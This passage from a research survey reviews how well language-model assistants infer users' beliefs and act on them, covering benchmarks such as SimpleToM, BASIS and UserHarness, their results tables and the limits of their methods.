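None of these tests meets every requirement, and even one that did could misjudge an assistant if it used only stories, because a narrator tells the reader who left the room and what happened next. In the budget request, the assistant has to infer whether the user looked at the shared drive, using only a few messages that the user may have written carelessly in places.

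Level 2 also changes in a conversation because it involves the assistant itself, which has to consider what its own messages have revealed. A model that only reads about Bob and Alice has not opened files without telling anyone, or given an earlier warning that Bob might have missed.

Finally, a story's author knows what each character believes. With real users, the researcher has to find out, for example by asking them, before the assistant replies, what they think about the file. Otherwise, the test can only compare the model's guess with another observer's.

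## Testing whether attributed beliefs improve the assistant's answers

A model can correctly report what someone believes and then ignore that belief when it chooses what to do. For example, an assistant might say, when asked, that the user thinks the shared copy is current, yet still send yesterday's file without warning that it is out of date. Several experiments have tested these abilities separately and found that models are much better at reporting beliefs than at using them. Telling a model to use the belief it has inferred often improves its answers, but researchers have mostly tested this in cases where the person's belief is false.

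### Reporting a belief and acting on it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish literal theory of mind (answering questions about other people's minds and behaviour) from functional theory of mind (acting accordingly). They had language models play simple games with very simple partners, and found that a model could be good at either one and poor at the other. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap.

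Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, measured a similar gap with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models answered three questions about each story:

- **Awareness.** Is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- **Behaviour.** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- **Judgement.** She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

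Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |

GPT-5 almost always answered correctly that the character lacked the information, but often predicted that the character would act on it anyway. Scores far below 50% on judgement can't come from guessing, and suggest that the models judged Mary as if she had the same information they did. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the judgement question on three models, and no model scored above 30% with any of these.

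The same error could make an assistant withhold a warning. In an example from the paper, Matt is a professional athlete who often eats at a burger restaurant, and his assistant has read that the burgers there contain a growth hormone. If the assistant assumes Matt knows this too, it will expect him to refuse the burgers and won't warn him.

The main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so the test can't detect a model that assumes everyone is ignorant. Gu and colleagues reply that when a character's beliefs are true, a model's answer doesn't show whether it reasoned from those beliefs or from the facts. That is true of a single question, but a test that included both aware and unaware characters could show the difference. GPT-5 was also the newest model tested, and stronger ones have since replaced it.

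### Reminding the model of its own answer

Gu and colleagues tried three ways of closing the gap: telling the model to consider everyone's mental state, telling it to think step by step, and putting its own answer to the awareness question in the prompt.

| Model and question | No help | Told to consider mental states | Told to think step by step | Reminded of its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5% | 47.3% | 62.8% | 82.8% |
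| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3% | 14.9% | 39.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, behaviour | 58.2% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, judgement | 10.0% | 9.9% | 35.2% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0% | 68.9% | 77.2% | 96.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9% | 27.1% | 39.4% | 84.1% |

Reminders helped most with predicting behaviour. One of GPT-4o's answers shows why step-by-step reasoning helped less. In the scenario, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's reasoning covered the danger of a bite but left out that the neighbour couldn't see the snake, and the model predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control.

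Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97.1% when the researchers combined the reminder with a more specific step-by-step prompt. They describe these hints as seemingly obvious, so the result is better evidence that the questions are answerable than of how a model would perform without hints.

Supplying the belief has also failed to improve answers. In *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025), GPT-4o-mini played a listener who hears remarks such as "Can you open the window?" If the handle is broken and only the listener knows, the remark is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If both know about the handle, and each knows that the other does, the speaker is probably asking whether the window can be opened anyway. In some versions, the prompt included what the other person believed, which is level 1 from the listener's point of view. The model still often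 chose the wrong action, and did no better than without this information. The model was small and is now old, and each version had only 40 situations.

### How BASIS tests help with a mistaken request

*BASIS*, the benchmark by Ruan and colleagues, tests whether a model can solve a user's problem when the request rests on a mistaken belief. Its 390 cases cover software engineering (100), personal preferences (120), education (100) and cultural differences (70).

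The team started from existing collections of questions and had a language model turn each one into a case. The table shows the parts of a case, using the Python example described earlier:

| Part of the case | Python example |
|---|---|
| What the user sees | An error saying that Python can't find a package |
| What the user believes | The package is missing |
| What the user asks for | Reinstall the package |
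| What is actually wrong | The program is running in a different Python environment |

Each case also has a profile of the user's background and habits, which helps explain the mistake. A language model then wrote ten turns of history showing what the user tried and what happened.

The assistant receives the observation and the request, with or without some of the history. It has to identify the belief, describe the user and propose a solution. In one of the cultural cases, a Western home cook wants to make Chinese hot pot broth by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water. The cook thinks the paste works like miso or a stock cube, but it is a dipping sauce. InternLM, a small model, suggested adding egg yolk or starch to help the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 explained what the paste was for and suggested another way to make the broth.

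To score the answers, Gemini 3 Flash breaks the correct answer to each case into a checklist, and Qwen3.8-27B marks each item as present or absent. The score is the percentage of items present.

### What guidance changed

In the main comparison, the model either gives the user's belief and a solution separately or has to use the belief it has inferred to guide the solution. Without any history, requiring the model to use the belief raised GPT-5.6 Sol's mean solution score from about 24 to 37, a large gain that still left most of the checklist unmet.

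Guidance didn't help every model in every domain. Claude Sonnet 5's score on preferences fell from 31.87 to 27.49. This may be because a short request contains little information about what someone prefers, so the model guesses wrong and bases its solution on that guess. *Beyond Words*, an earlier version of the paper, tested older models. Without a history, most of them identified beliefs less accurately in the preference cases than in the software or cultural ones.

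GPT-5.6 Sol's guided scores rose further with five turns of history, and again with ten. But the researchers tested unguided answers only when the model had no history, so the results don't show whether guidance still helps once the model has seen what the user tried.

History also gives the model information about the problem itself. If a user reinstalls a package twice and the error remains, the assistant learns that the package probably wasn't missing, even if it never considers what the user thinks. The turn-by-turn results for another model, MiniMax-M2.1, suggest that this matters:

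| Domain | Belief score, no history | Belief score, ten turns | Solution score, no history | Solution score, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 56.9 | 60.4 | 29.5 | 61.5 |
| Preferences | 36.4 | 54.2 | 34.6 | 74.3 |
| Education | 46.7 | 51.4 | 51.3 | 71.0 |
| Culture | 49.2 | 61.3 | 36.2 | 66.3 |

In software, the solution score doubled while the belief score hardly changed. Better belief attribution can't explain most of that gain.

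### Step-by-step reasoning, true beliefs and shuffled beliefs

A guided answer might improve just because the model generates more reasoning. Ruan and colleagues therefore included a comparison with a general instruction to reason step by step that doesn't mention the user's belief.

*Beyond Words* also replaced the model's own inference with the correct belief and profile, or with those of a randomly chosen user from another case. This shuffled version contains the same kind of text, so it should also help if extra text or a hint to think about the user is enough. The table gives average solution scores over the paper's four domains.

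| Model and history | Model's own inference | Correct belief and profile | Another user's belief and profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, none | 48.2 | 57.1 | 38.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1, none | 37.9 | 48.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 27.0 | 32.2 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ten turns | 68.6 | 72.6 | 67.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1, ten turns | 68.3 | 69.8 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ten turns | 52.4 | 54.8 | 47.0 |

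Without conversation history, a wrong belief and profile lowered each model's score about as much as a correct belief and profile raised it. With ten turns of history, the correct information raised scores less, and the shuffled information lowered Gemini's score by less than a point, presumably because the history contradicted that information.

These results show that the content of what the models read about the user affects their answers. They are weaker evidence about the mistakes an assistant would make in practice, because a randomly chosen belief usually concerns another problem, such as hot pot in a case about Python. An assistant's own wrong guess would be more plausible, and the model might rely on it more.

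Telling a model what the user actually believes also gives it a hint about the solution, because every user in the test is mistaken and the model can rule out the cause the user blames. Even so, this didn't always help. MiniMax's software score fell from 29.5 to 25.6 when it received the user's actual belief without the profile or any history.

### Training a small model to use beliefs

In *Beyond Words*, Ruan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 6,522 cases by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. The solution counted for 40% of the reward, the belief and the profile for 25% each, and the format for 10%. The first stage of training used histories of three to ten turns, and the second used mostly longer ones.

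In the current version, the trained model's solution scores over five runs averaged 4.0 points higher than the original's without history, 8.9 higher with five turns and 9.5 higher with ten. Its belief scores also rose in every domain, with or without history.

In one example, a developer's Django web application connects to a database, but Django's command-line tool for the same database fails with a certificate error. The developer thinks the tool is looking for the certificate files in the wrong folder and asks for full file paths, but the tool never passes the certificate settings on. Both models recognised the developer's belief. The original model accepted it and changed the paths, while the trained model passed on the missing settings. The researchers picked these two answers because they contrast clearly, so the example doesn't show how often training makes such a difference.

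The results in *Beyond Words* were less consistent. None of its training cases were about culture, and the trained model's solution score on culture rose from 41.9 to 48.0 with ten turns of history but fell from 23.8 to 13.6 with none. The paper's current version does not report this drop.

Neither set of results shows how much of the improvement came from attributing beliefs. The reward also covered the solution, so the model could have become better at solving problems or at writing answers that satisfy the checklist. Training a second copy with a reward for solutions alone would help separate these effects.

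### What BASIS leaves unmeasured

**Users who are right.** The instructions for generating cases require the user to be firmly convinced of something false. A model therefore can't lose points for correcting someone who was right. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose guidance adds 13 points when the user is mistaken, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and takes away d points when the user is right. If m is the share of users who are mistaken, guidance improves the average only when

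13m > d(1 − m)

Wang and colleagues found false presuppositions in 13% of real questions to chatbots. If users are mistaken at that rate, guidance no longer helps overall once d exceeds about 1.9 points. At 23%, the share of instructions with an error in the coding sessions described earlier, the limit is about 3.9 points. So even a modest tendency to contradict users who are right could cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured d for these models.

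The team published the prompts that create and score the cases, but not the one that asks for a guided solution. If that prompt implies that the user is mistaken, some of the gain comes from the hint. The scoring could reward such a hint directly, because the instructions for writing the checklists require an answer to explicitly refute any misconception. An assistant that fixed the Python environment without mentioning the user's mistake might lose a point.

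The prompt for generating the synthetic histories instructs the simulated user to treat the false belief as true in every action, and to try harder when something fails instead of changing their mind. The stated purpose is to make the belief possible to infer. Real users may try several explanations at once or give up, which would make their beliefs harder to identify. Separately, human experts rated how well the material supported each checklist item, and mostly gave at least 4 out of 5. These ratings show that the cases are coherent, but not that they resemble real conversations.

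Qwen3.8-27B marks the answers and is also one of the models tested. On 300 answers that people also marked, its solution scores agreed closely with theirs, with a weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That makes the scores credible overall, but it doesn't rule out some bias towards its own answers. Such bias would affect the ranking of the models more than the improvement measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Qwen3.8-27B marked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers both with and without guidance.

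Other researchers have built user models into coding agents, as in *TOM-SWE* (2025). In *Beyond Words*, Ruan and colleagues argue that most work on ambiguous requests treats what users say as incomplete but reliable. An agent designed on that assumption could learn a user's unstated preferences but would miss the user's false beliefs, so a good test of a coding agent would include both.

### Keeping the beliefs outside the model

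*UserHarness* replaces most of the model's free reasoning with a record of who believes what. For each event in a story, the program does the following:

1. It works out what each character could see or hear.
2. It changes a character's beliefs only if the new information reached that character.
3. It predicts what the character will do from their goal and beliefs.
4. It compares each possible answer with this record and rejects any that contradicts it.

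A language model helps translate the story into this form and checks the result. The researchers compared the program with direct questions and with a "ledger" prompt, which has the model organise its reasoning around observations, beliefs, goals and actions. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of story questions.

| Model | Direct question | Ledger prompt | UserHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
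| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 77.7% | 95.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 79.7% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.9% | 37.8% | 93.9% |

Claude Opus did best with the program, at 95.94%. The ledger helped GPT-5.4 a little but made Qwen3-8B much worse, so telling a small model to write down everyone's beliefs can hurt its performance if it mixes those beliefs up.

The program succeeds partly because the stories are so regular. Without a language model, its rules averaged 75.6% and correctly answered every question in ToMi, a set of stories about moved objects. The team had refined the rules using the test questions, but not the answers. On BigToM, which has more varied stories, the rules scored 6.75% alone and 95.4% when combined with Qwen3-32B. Requests to an assistant are even more varied, so rules written for stories would probably cover few of them.

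When the researchers let models overrule the record freely, accuracy fell for every model they tried, because many of the conclusions the models rejected were correct. An assistant with a record of the user's beliefs should likewise require evidence, such as something the user says or does, before changing it.

Most of the remaining errors were on questions about deeper nested beliefs, what characters would do next, and what they wanted from one another. The last two are close to what an assistant has to infer from a request. *UserHarness* adds good evidence that an explicit record improves answers about beliefs, but it doesn't test whether people get better help. The card-sorting experiment with human teachers, described earlier, came closer to testing that because it measured how people responded to what the program said.

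### From belief to action in games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the point where models lose useful information. In some of their games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in each round. The opponent follows a fixed strategy that the model has to work out from past moves.

The best choice depends on how likely the opponent is to play each letter and on how many points each combination pays.

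The researchers trained simple classifiers to read such beliefs from the models' internal activations, and also asked the models to state them. The classifiers were more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five comparisons, including guesses about an opponent's strategy and about another player's hidden card in a poker game. The exception was a secret word in a guessing game, for which the researchers had to read the activations differently.

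The models often failed to choose the action that their internal beliefs supported. Acting optimally on those beliefs would have earned more in about 95% of games. Part of the loss came from the models' preference for one letter, A or B, whatever it stood for. Putting the beliefs into the prompt gave them a stronger influence on the models' choices, but the models still didn't consistently earn more.

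This shows something that SimpleToM and BASIS can't, because they test only a model's answers. If an assistant gives a poor reply, it may have failed to infer the user's belief, to report it, or to use it, and each fault needs a different remedy. But a classifier may find information that the model doesn't treat as a belief. The main experiments also used medium-sized open models, and the prompt for the repeated games told them to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first.

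For the budget request, a developer could test these steps separately. The assistant would first state whether the user thinks the shared copy is current, then choose a reply twice, once with that statement in its prompt and once without. If it identifies the belief correctly but still sends yesterday's file, a more detailed model of the user won't help. The developer could instead calculate each reply's value outside the language model, as in the earlier example of sending or asking, and use the model only to estimate the probabilities and write the message.
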